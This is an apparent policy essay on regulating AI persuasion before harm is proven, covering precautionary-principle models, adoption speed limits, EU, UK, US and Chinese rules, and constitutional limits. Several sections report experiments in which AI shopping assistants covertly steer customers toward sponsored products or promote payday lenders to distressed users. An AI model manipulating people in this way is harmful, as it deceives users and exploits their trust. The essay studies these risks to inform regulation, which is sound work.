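Many environmental laws and treaties deal with missing evidence through the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. Governments adopted a weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage might be serious or irreversible. A group of scientists, officials and activists wrote a stronger version in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity.

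The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the strong version of the precautionary principle, argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Long drug trials protect patients from dangerous medicines but keep good ones from people who need them. A ban on nuclear power removes the risk of a reactor accident but may lead a country to burn more coal. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one risk at a time. They also dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so a new danger worries them more than a missed benefit.

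A ban on all persuasive chatbots would run into this objection, since it would also remove the chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories. The objection is weaker when most of the risk comes from not regulating. A law that stopped shops from secretly steering customers would reduce their income and might end some free services, but it is hard to name a danger it would create. Sunstein could point out that large costs can themselves damage people's health, but the income lost from hidden steering would have to be very large before this mattered.

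Sunstein calls the weak version of the precautionary principle sensible and suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public about the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. But this scale works badly for harms that are hard to observe, because the evidence may stay weak even when the harms are serious.

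Sunstein's later article, *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), defends a narrower principle based on option value. Regulators who don't know how large an irreversible harm will be should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it. How much they should pay depends on what they would lose by taking the precaution and by not taking it, because the precaution may also be irreversible. He thinks "wait and learn" makes sense only when little is lost by delaying the decision.

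### A worked example

A simple calculation can combine these considerations. Suppose a practice brings benefits worth B in each period. With probability p it also does harm H in each period, and H is greater than B. After one period, the regulator learns whether the practice is harmful, and T more periods follow.

A regulator that waits allows the practice in the first period. If it turns out to be harmful, the regulator tries to ban it, but fails with probability q because the practice has become locked in. A regulator that acts early bans the practice at once. If it turns out to be harmless, the regulator lifts the ban with probability s, and otherwise the ban stays. The average results are:

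waiting = (B − pH) + (1 − p)TB − pqT(H − B)

acting early = (1 − p)sTB

Acting early is better when

pqT(H − B) > (B − pH) + (1 − p)TB(1 − s)

The left side is the expected loss from a harmful practice that nobody manages to stop. On the right, the first term is society's average gain from allowing the practice for one period, and the second is the expected loss from a needless ban that nobody lifts.

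Let B = 1, H = 3, p = 0.3 and T = 10. If the regulator has a 50% chance of lifting a needless ban (s = 0.5), the inequality becomes 6q > 0.1 + 3.5, so acting early is better only if a late ban would fail more than 60% of the time. If that chance is 90%, the inequality becomes 6q > 0.1 + 0.7, and acting early is better if a late ban would fail more than about 13% of the time. The next table also varies the probability of harm.

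| Probability that the practice is harmful | Failure rate of late bans above which acting early wins, if s = 0.5 | The same, if s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Acting early never wins | 80% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 20% | Any risk of failure |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured p, q or s for AI persuasion. Past cases give only hints. Late rules succeeded against telemarketers and trans fats but did much less about online tracking, and the NIH loosened its DNA guidelines far more readily than Parliament changed the Locomotive Acts. But some of the results depend little on the numbers chosen. The number of later periods hardly matters once there are more than a few, because both kinds of mistake last equally long. And a regulator that can reliably undo its mistakes needs much less evidence of lock-in before acting.

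The threshold depends heavily on B, which includes only the benefits that the rule would remove. A ban on persuasive chatbots would remove all their benefits, but a ban on hidden sponsorship would still let shops recommend products openly. If the narrower rule halved B to 0.5 and prevented the same harm, the threshold would fall from 60% to 18%.

### If the regulator cannot see the harm

The calculation so far assumes that the regulator learns the truth after one period. For AI persuasion that is doubtful, because most people don't notice the steering. Suppose that the regulator detects real harm only with probability d. A harmful practice then ends only if the regulator detects the harm and the late ban also succeeds, so the chance that it continues is

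1 − d(1 − q)

The chance that the harm continues takes the place of q. If a late ban would fail only 20% of the time but the regulator detects only half of harmful practices, that chance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 60%. Poor detection therefore has the same effect as lock-in, because even an industry that would not resist a ban can go on harming people if nobody detects the practice. With s = 0.9, the threshold is 13%, so the regulator should act early. With s = 0.5, the threshold is also 60%, so acting early and waiting are equally good.

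Poor detection can also undermine an early ban, because a regulator that sees no harm may lift a ban that people need. Suppose it lifts the ban with the same probability s whenever it has found no harm, whether or not the practice is really harmless. Then the number to compare with the threshold is

1 − d(1 − q) − s(1 − d)

With d = 0.5 and q = 0.2, this is 0.35 when s = 0.5, so waiting is better. When s = 0.9 it is 0.15, and acting early is only slightly better. So poor detection is a strong argument for an early ban only if the regulator would insist on positive evidence of safety before lifting it. That requirement would also make some needless bans last longer.

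In the simpler version, where the regulator lifts only needless bans, raising d from 0.5 to 1 would reduce the expected loss from waiting by 6 × 0.4, or 2.4. That is more than the practice's total benefits over two periods. A regulator could therefore gain a lot from better detection whether it acts early or waits.

### A ban may stop the learning

An early ban may also keep the regulator from learning whether the banned product is harmful. If a regulator bans persuasive shopping assistants and never finds out, it has no grounds for lifting the ban, so s is zero. In the example, acting early would then make sense only if a late ban failed 118% of the time, which is impossible. The case for the early ban therefore depends on the regulator continuing to learn while the ban is in force.

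Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish between information that people can get only by carrying out an activity and information they can get some other way. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, but biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting down the forest. If people can learn about an activity's effects only by doing it, the case for allowing some of it is stronger. How much to allow depends on how quickly the information accumulates.

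Some effects of AI persuasion can be studied before deployment, while others emerge only in real use. Salvi and colleagues showed that an assistant can steer shoppers, and no shop had to deploy one for the study. But learning how customers respond to the same assistant over a year requires observing real use. Because large effects show up in small samples, a regulator could allow a small trial to look for them and restrict everything else.

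### Slow or fast adoption?

Economists who model the adoption of AI disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to go slowly, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about the dangers as time passes, however much it uses the technology. Adoption should then be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. They also find that if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, society should adopt the technology more slowly when technical progress is faster.

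Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harm shows up only through use. In his model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the probability of finding out in the first period equals that period's adoption as a share of full adoption, so full adoption in the first period reveals for certain whether AI is harmful.

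Suppose again that the benefit is 1 and the possible harm 3, and that a benefit in the second period counts for 0.9 of one in the first. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the probability of harm were below 33%. If the planner can learn from use and withdraw the technology at no cost, the limit rises to about 49%. At a 40% probability of harm, for example, full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But there is a 60% chance that AI proves harmless and brings a benefit in the second period, which is worth 0.54. (The formula printed in the January 2024 draft gives a limit of 90%, because it has a minus sign where the payoffs require a plus.)

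If the technology cannot be withdrawn, the planner should again be cautious. With the same numbers and a 30% probability of harm, the planner would start at about 59% of full scale. That is enough to have a good chance of revealing the harm, and it limits the damage if the harm is real.

Gans also warns that even the prospect of regulation can discourage innovation. He cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% when the law seemed likely to make their suppliers liable for more injuries.

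Gans's case for fast adoption depends on harm becoming visible when people use the technology. If full adoption revealed real harm only half the time, the 49% limit would fall to about 40%. If it never did, the limit would return to 33%, and the planner would learn nothing from wider use. Because hidden steering is hard to notice, AI persuasion is probably closer to these cases than to the one Gans had in mind. A company might learn a great deal from randomized comparisons on its own customers, but the regulator would learn only if it could see the results.

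### Limits on the speed of growth

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company deciding how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be beneficial or dangerous. The company learns about the technology both as the scale increases and as time passes. It cares less than society does about the harm, or gains more than society does from success. It also knows at least as much as the regulator, who cannot tell how much more it knows.

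In one model, the regulator's best policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale of the technology that the regulator raises as it learns more. The company pays no tax or penalty below the cap and may not exceed it. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it controlled development and had only its own information. This policy gives the best worst-case guarantee. Whatever the company knows and however little it cares about the harm, society does at least as well on average as if the regulator had made every decision itself.

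The company's private knowledge does no damage in the model because the company wants to expand more than society wants it to. If even this company grows more slowly than the speed limit allows, it has probably learned something worrying or wants to keep the option of stopping, and society benefits from its caution in both cases. Taxing growth below the limit could distort those choices. Among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one a regulator would never have a reason to abandon partway through, so companies can believe it will last.

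The cap also protects against a danger described in their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024). A company that sees no disaster becomes slightly more optimistic, just enough to justify continuing by its own standards but not by society's. They call this "weak optimism". Because it can continue until a disaster happens, they conclude that the cap should move only when the regulator's own beliefs change. A seller of persuasive AI could become optimistic in the same way because customers don't complain, but customers who had been successfully steered wouldn't be expected to complain either.

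To set a speed limit, a regulator still needs an initial estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful. Koh and Sanguanmoo also don't settle where to set the limit, who should decide, or how to monitor it. In hindsight, they think the 2023 call for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems was premature, because continued scaling has taught people a lot without causing significant harm.

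### Which assumptions fit persuasion?

The next table compares the main assumptions behind these models with what is known about AI persuasion.

| Assumption | How well it fits |
|---|---|
| Once the technology has grown, nobody can shrink it | Poorly for the software, which is easy to change; better for the income that companies come to rely on |
| Companies know at least as much as regulators | Well, since they hold the conversations and the sales data |
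| The regulator can measure the scale | Well if companies have to report it; they now publish little |
| Wider use reveals harm | Poorly, unless somebody runs a comparison |
| The technology is either harmful or harmless | Poorly, since the same assistant can help one customer and exploit another |
| The answer stays the same over time | Poorly, since companies replace the models and instructions often |
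| A dangerous technology is also bad for the company | Poorly for paid steering |

The guarantee for speed limits depends on the last assumption. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a dangerous technology harms the company too, though less than it harms society, which is why the company's caution is reassuring. This may be realistic for an AI system that could cause a disaster. But a shop that steers customers toward worse products may profit because they are worse, for example if the makers of bad products pay the highest commissions. Acemoglu and Lensman give a similar example, in which AI disinformation on social media is disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Such a shop would expand as fast as the cap allowed when steering was harmful, and might hold back only when steering wasn't profitable.

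A low enough cap would still limit the damage. But the regulator could not treat a company's decision to expand slowly as a sign of prudence, and it would have to collect its own evidence about harm.

The worked example also assumes that the answer stays the same, which is a problem because evidence of safety or harm may no longer apply once a company replaces its model. The regulator could learn something that lasts longer by studying what companies reward their assistants for, since an assistant rewarded for each sale has the same incentive to steer customers whichever model it runs on.

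## Which rules already reach AI persuasion before harm is proven?

Suppose a shop offers an AI shopping agent that earns a commission on each sale and quietly steers adults to sponsored goods. These goods cost no more than the alternatives and work just as well, so no customer suffers a measurable loss. The EU's ban on manipulative AI probably doesn't cover this agent, because the ban requires significant harm. The new American laws on companion chatbots mostly protect children. Ordinary consumer law in both Europe and the United States probably does cover the agent, because the shop hides the payment.

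### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative, or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) sets the same harm threshold for systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

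A regulator can act before anyone is harmed, but it has to predict that significant harm is likely. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind the courts, cover physical, psychological and economic harm. The relevant factors include how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it can be reversed. The guidelines exempt "lawful persuasion", which is open about its aims and leaves people free to decide.

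The shopping agent might meet every condition except harm, since the book experiment showed that such an assistant can change what people choose. If the sponsored goods were slightly worse, a regulator could try adding up the small losses. For example, five million customers who each overpaid by €2 would have lost €10 million in total. The Act mentions harm to groups and harm that accumulates over time, but it is unclear whether a court would accept this argument, and the test case has no losses to add.

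The ban is more useful against sellers of bad products. One example in the guidelines is a system that targets ads for predatory loans at people in poor neighborhoods who are desperate for money. Similarly, most of the models that Maier and colleagues told to promote payday lenders did so to a user in financial distress.

### Laws against hiding a payment

The preamble to the AI Act notes that EU consumer law still applies to unfair selling, whether or not the seller uses AI. The main law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, describes the existing law as a general safety net covering any trader who targets EU consumers, including traders based elsewhere. Since May 2022, the directive's blacklist of practices that are always unfair has included showing search results without disclosing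 that a seller paid for a higher place.

A court might decide that a chatbot's recommendation isn't a search result. Hiding the recommendation's commercial purpose would still be misleading if it was likely to lead the average consumer to a different decision, which doesn't have to be a worse one. In the book experiment, some of the steered customers gave up their book once they learned about the sponsors, which is some evidence that hiding the sponsorship had affected their choice.

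British law is similar. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, published guidance for businesses that use AI agents. It isn't binding, but it confirms that a business is as responsible for its AI agents as for its human ones, according to the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. The authority can fine companies up to 10% of global turnover, according to the law firm Ashurst's *Free agent?*. CMS's *AI shopping agents* points out that the companies behind these agents have a motive to use high-pressure tactics, such as false countdown timers, when they earn a percentage of sales.

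In the United States, the FTC can act against "unfair" or "deceptive" practices. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The shopping agent would probably not meet that test. To be deceptive, a practice needs only to include a misleading statement or omission likely to affect a reasonable customer's choice.

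The FTC has used the deception test against hidden payments for recommendations. In 2020 it settled with LendEDU, a student loan comparison site that called its rankings objective while selling the higher positions. The company paid $350,000, and the case did not depend on proof that any borrower had taken a worse loan. But LendEDU had made a false claim about itself. If a shopping agent never claimed to be impartial, the FTC would have to argue that customers assume it is. FTC staff took roughly that view of search engines in 2002 and 2013, when they told the companies to distinguish paid results from ordinary ones. In 2023 Michael Atleson, then an FTC lawyer, wrote that people should know if an AI product is steering them because of a commercial relationship.

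The steering is probably already illegal, and nobody has to prove harm. These laws are hard to apply mainly because a regulator has to find out about the payment, which the customer may not know about and the transcript may not show.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would turn the 2005 directive into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the law requires this change before the Commission can enforce consumer law itself in large cross-border cases, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force and, under the published timetable, would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

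Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise distort their economic behavior. The EU already has a similar rule for online platforms, but Article 10 would cover every trader with an online interface. It would also add ten manipulative designs, often called dark patterns, to the blacklist, bringing it to 62 practices. According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the new entries include creating a false impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice.

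Article 10 does not require proof of harm, but it may not apply well to conversations. The blacklisted designs mostly concern screens and buttons, while the book assistant worked by praising some books and describing others flatly. The general ban might cover this if a court treats a chatbot's wording as part of its interface.

The Commission could extend the list of manipulative designs without a new law, which would help if sellers find new techniques faster than lawmakers can legislate. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power and want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices. But EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law to the legislature, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over whether a new ban counts as an essential element.

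The proposal deals with AI most directly in Article 26, which covers software that can make contracts for a consumer. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by the Irish law firm William Fry, customers first using an agent would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some purchases (such as those above a set price), or none. But if the agent's provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, such as a commission, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation every time, whatever the customer chose.

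This would apply to the shopping agent without anyone having to show that customers lost money. It would also make hidden commissions less attractive, because customers who want an agent that acts alone would have to choose one without hidden commissions. Christoph Busch, a law professor quoted in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), argues that the proposal fills a gap, since neither the AI Act nor the EU's law on online platforms regulates AI buying agents. Busch is not a neutral judge of the proposal, because the Commission's impact assessment cites his work on such agents.

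Article 26 covers only software that can make contracts or take other legally binding steps, although Dolejš notes that an agent would remain covered even if the user approves every purchase. An assistant that only makes recommendations, as in the book experiment, would probably come under the general rules on misleading customers instead. Article 26 also excludes financial services, where bad advice can cost a customer far more than a bad book recommendation.

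Critics also object that the proposal relies too much on consumers to protect themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) makes this argument in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, written for the campaign group European Digital Rights, though she welcomes much of the proposal. Article 26, for example, leaves customers to decide what a disclosed commission means. The Commission's impact assessment had favored banning personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal bans only personalized advertising that targets minors or uses sensitive data such as health records.

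The Commission estimates that the whole package would prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer losses, including the value of consumers' time. That figure covers subscription traps, addictive designs and much else, so it is little help in estimating losses from AI agents.

### Companion chatbots in the United States

American states have regulated companion chatbots faster than any other form of AI persuasion. Twelve had passed laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in effect. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

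All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to refer users to help if they show signs of suicidal thoughts. Ten add stronger protections for minors, generally including reasonable measures against emotional dependence and manipulative ways of keeping them engaged. These duties depend on the type of product and its features, so a state doesn't have to show that a particular chatbot has hurt anyone.

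Every state except Hawaii exempts chatbots that serve business purposes or other narrow functions. A shop's assistant would therefore usually fall outside these laws. Even where one applied, it would mainly require the assistant to identify itself as AI, and the customers in the book experiment already knew it was AI.

New York went further on October 28, 2026, when its governor signed S9051B. According to *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), the law restricts twelve kinds of chatbot behavior toward users under 18. These include plainly dangerous behavior, such as encouraging suicide, but also selling points of many chatbots, such as flattery, simulated emotions, personal opinions, and the use of personal details the user revealed more than twelve hours earlier. The state's attorney general can add to the list.

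The law does not require intent to manipulate, so it also affects helpful behavior. The Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar containing peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier message to warn the child. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could force companies to restrict tutoring tools.

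S9051B covers many more products than its subject suggests. A general-purpose assistant can count as a companion if it gives ongoing, adaptive responses, though there are exceptions. Operators must treat users as children until they establish that the users are adults. If a shopping agent met the definition and the shop had not checked customers' ages, the law might stop the agent from telling a customer that it loved a novel, but the shop could still take money to recommend the book in neutral language.

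California's 2026 law, SB 1119, relies more on procedure than New York's. Brinsa reports that it generally asks companies to take reasonable measures against harmful behavior, assess the risks and undergo independent audits. It also restricts advertising to children and the use of their data, and requires default settings that only a parent can change, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*. A single forbidden reply from a chatbot might break New York's law, whereas a company in California can point to the precautions it took.

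Connecticut bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A regulator could enforce this by testing the product, without obtaining private conversations or finding a child who came to harm. But almost any modern language model can flatter a user or profess love if prompted in the right way, so the rule's reach will depend largely on how strictly courts read "reasonably foreseeable". Some companies may find it simplest to exclude minors.

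### Thresholds based on what a model can do

AI developers can also test how persuasive a model is before releasing it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most powerful models and names four risks that developers must always assess. One is "harmful manipulation", which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers. The others are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

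OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other companies signed the code, but Meta refused. Each signatory decides how much manipulative ability is too much, subject to the Commission's oversight. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

Google DeepMind added its own threshold for manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would be the expected result. A model that reaches the threshold gets a safety review before release. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it.

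OpenAI's 2023 safety framework tracked persuasion along with cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy, and barred the release of any model that still rated "high" on any of them after safeguards. GPT-4o, released in 2024, rated "medium" for persuasion, the highest of its four scores. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked risks. It said it would handle the problem in other ways, such as investigating misuse and banning the use of its models for political campaigning.

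There is a reasonable case for the change, because persuasion does harm through particular uses, and a company that watches for campaigns and scams may prevent more of it than one that scores the model's persuasiveness. But the change also removed a limit that might soon have applied. "High" meant roughly as persuasive as a nationally influential politician or journalist, and a model that out-argues champion debaters could plausibly qualify. OpenAI signed the EU code, so it still has to assess manipulation for the Commission, even though its own framework no longer treats manipulation as a reason to hold back a model.

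None of these thresholds would help with the shopping agent. They deal with severe, large-scale harm and apply to the developer, but the shop writes the sales instruction. The five models in the book experiment also had similar results, which suggests that hidden selling doesn't require an exceptionally persuasive model.

### China

China regulates emotional persuasion through its rules on human-like AI services. The country's internet regulator published a draft in December 2025, and the final version took effect in July 2026. The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. They forbid providers from using emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions. A provider must also carry out a safety assessment when it reaches one million registered users.

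These rules would not cover a shopping agent without emotional interaction. Such an agent would be more likely to break an older rule. Since May 2023, Chinese internet advertising rules have required sellers to mark products clearly as advertisements when their ranking depends on payment.

### Federal limits on state laws

The U.S. federal government has spent more effort on limiting state AI laws than on writing its own rules about persuasion. The Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a group of Justice Department lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national standard that would override them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and New York and California adopted new chatbot laws in 2026.

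The order told officials not to propose overriding state laws that protect children. That exception favors the companion laws, which mostly concern minors, but it would not cover a state law against hidden steering of adult shoppers.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from companion chatbots and how they test them for harm. The FTC can issue such orders without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects the case, whoever wins, to guide other plaintiffs and show lawmakers which chatbot behavior they might prohibit.

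### Rules on political persuasion

An EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. Paid political messages must carry a label naming the sponsor, and advertisers may not use sensitive data to target people. The rules apply whether or not the sponsor uses AI, so they would probably cover a campaign that paid for an AI canvasser. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU rather than comply, so the rules removed some lawful messages as well as abusive ones.

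In the United States, the FCC ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need a person's consent before using them. The ruling would cover calls like those made by Ashley, the AI caller in the 2023 Pennsylvania campaign. It concerns voices, so it doesn't stop campaigns from using AI to hold conversations by text message.

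### The shopping agent under each rule

| Rule | What makes it apply | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Significant harm, actual or likely | In force since February 2025 | Probably not |
| EU and British consumer law | Hidden commercial purpose | In force | Probably |
| American ban on deceptive practices | Misleading statement or omission that affects choices | In force | Probably |
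| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Manipulative interface | Proposed | Unclear |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 | Payment for proposing a contract | Proposed | Yes, if the agent can buy things |
| Twelve state companion laws | Companion features, with extra duties for minors | Three in effect, nine due in 2027 | Generally not |
| New York's S9051B | Listed behavior toward anyone not known to be an adult | Signed in October 2026 | Perhaps its flattery, not its steering |
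| California's SB 1119 | Companion chatbots available to children | Enacted in 2026 | Probably not |
| EU code of practice | Manipulative ability of the most powerful models | Voluntary | No |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Manipulative ability that could cause severe harm | Company policy since 2025 | No |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Emotional interaction | In force since July 2026 | Probably not |
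| China's internet advertising rules | Unmarked paid ranking | In force since May 2023 | Probably |

The rules most likely to apply to the agent all concern the hidden payment. Adding a clear "Sponsored" label would probably bring the shop into compliance with most of them, but most people in the book experiment chose a sponsored book despite the labels. A government that objected to the persuasion itself would need a different kind of rule, which would face constitutional obstacles in the United States.

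### What the US Constitution allows

The First Amendment protects most speech, and courts require strong reasons for restricting speech because of its content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The state relied on psychological studies that linked such games to aggression, but the Court found that they showed correlation rather than cause and that the effects were small. It held that the state had to identify an actual problem and prove a direct causal link. By that standard, a state could not easily restrict political or emotional conversation with a chatbot on the evidence now available.

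Advertising gets less First Amendment protection than most other speech. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Central Hudson* (1980), the government may ban misleading advertising outright. To restrict truthful advertising for a lawful product, it must show that the rule directly serves a substantial government interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Court made it easier still to require sellers to disclose plain facts that prevent deception. A law requiring an AI agent to disclose its commission therefore looks safe, because hidden payment can count as deception.

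A ban on openly sponsored persuasion would be much harder to defend. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using pharmacy records to tailor their sales pitches to individual doctors. It held that a state may not burden speech because it finds the speech too persuasive. That reasoning would apply readily to a law that stopped AI agents from personalizing honest arguments.

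Two cases about selling in person suggest how much proof of harm a court might require:

- In *Ohralik* (1978) an Ohio lawyer had signed up two young accident victims, one of them in a hospital bed. The Court let the state punish the lawyer without evidence that either client had suffered. It reasoned that the rule existed to prevent harm, and that such conversations happen out of public view, which makes abuse hard to prove.
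- In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993) the Court struck down Florida's ban on accountants approaching possible clients. Florida had no studies or even anecdotes to show that the harm was real. The Court distinguished accountants from lawyers, who are "trained in the art of persuasion", and noted that the accountants' clients were experienced business people.

Like the lawyer, an AI sales agent is skilled at persuasion and talks to customers in private. The comparison is weaker for someone choosing a novel at home, who can close the window and isn't under pressure from an injury. The kind of evidence may also matter. In *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995), the Court narrowly upheld a rule that lawyers must wait 30 days before writing to accident victims, relying largely on surveys and complaints from the public. Experiments like Salvi's are more rigorous than those surveys and show an effect on choices,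 but they don't show that customers ended up worse off or resented the persuasion.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Character.AI by a mother whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with one of its chatbots. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words, but Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question. Even if a chatbot has no rights of its own, a shop or campaign that instructs one could still claim to be speaking through it.

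Laws on election deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings) show how courts may treat rules on political persuasion. In 2024 California banned distributing materially deceptive election content that was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law within weeks and struck it down in August 2025. One objection was that the law punished speech without requiring actual harm, as defamation law generally does. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act also uses the phrase "reasonably likely", so an American version could be struck down for political speech, though it might survive for deceptive sales.

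## Which early measures fit what is known?

Existing consumer law probably forbids a shop from hiding that sponsors pay for its AI assistant's recommendations. Most proposals for new rules go further, or try to make hidden payments easier to find. The case for each proposal depends on whether evidence suggests it would work, what burden it would impose if AI persuasion proved harmless, whether lawmakers could undo it, and whether it would help them learn about AI persuasion.

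### Labels

Many countries already require labels on advertisements, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act would make AI buying agents disclose commissions. Labels cost little, and repealing a labeling rule would disrupt nobody. But in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, the label and warning barely reduced steering, and the assistant sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality. A labeling rule could at least forbid assistants from doing this.

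The researchers suspect that people noticed the label without connecting it to how the assistant was arguing. A blunter notice, such as "This shop has told its assistant to talk you into buying this book", might work better, but nobody has tested one. Labels do help researchers, who could use them to count the paid messages in any conversation they obtained.

### Keeping sponsors out of the answers

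Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims. The system that writes the answers would have no information about who is paying, and ads would appear in separate boxes. The evidence for this is fairly good, because the assistant that merely listed sponsored books first steered hardly anyone toward them.

Telling an assistant to be fair is a weaker remedy. When Maier and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4o to serve only the customer but left the sponsors in its instructions, it still recommended the sponsored flight in 26% of trials, down from 45%.

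Large AI companies mostly promise this separation already. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed their published policies as of May and found that they were converging on clearly labeled, visually separate ads. OpenAI lists the independence of ChatGPT's answers among the things that "will always remain true". Turning that promise into law would cost OpenAI little of its current income and stop it from dropping the promise later. Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, warned AI companies in January 2026 that ads woven into a conversation could look identical to any other reply.

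The rule would cost more for a shop that earns money by steering customers, and it would need careful drafting. A shop can push its own brands without any sponsor, so the rule would also need to keep information about profit margins from the assistant. A company could train a model to favor a brand, and this would not show up in the model's instructions. A sponsored agent that openly works for a business would need an exemption, since it is not presented as neutral.

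Lawmakers could easily repeal the rule, and shops could restore their old instructions in minutes. But a complete ban would end the practice regulators want to study, so they might allow small supervised trials.

### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and trustees have a fiduciary duty to put their clients' interests before their own. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that conversational AI currently has no such duty. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026) argues that developers owe this duty to an assistant's long-term users, because developers control the assistant and users come to rely on it without being able to check whose interests it serves. In his view, a developer who designs an assistant to seem attentive and concerned has in effect promised to act for the user, whatever the contract says.

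Under the duty, a developer with a conflict of interest would have to eliminate or neutralize the conflict, or stop the activity. The developer could breach the duty without leaving any user worse off, so the duty suits harms that are hard to observe. But Lange thinks that offering a single-session tool involves a weaker promise than offering a companion or an adviser, so the duty might not cover a shopping assistant that a customer uses once.

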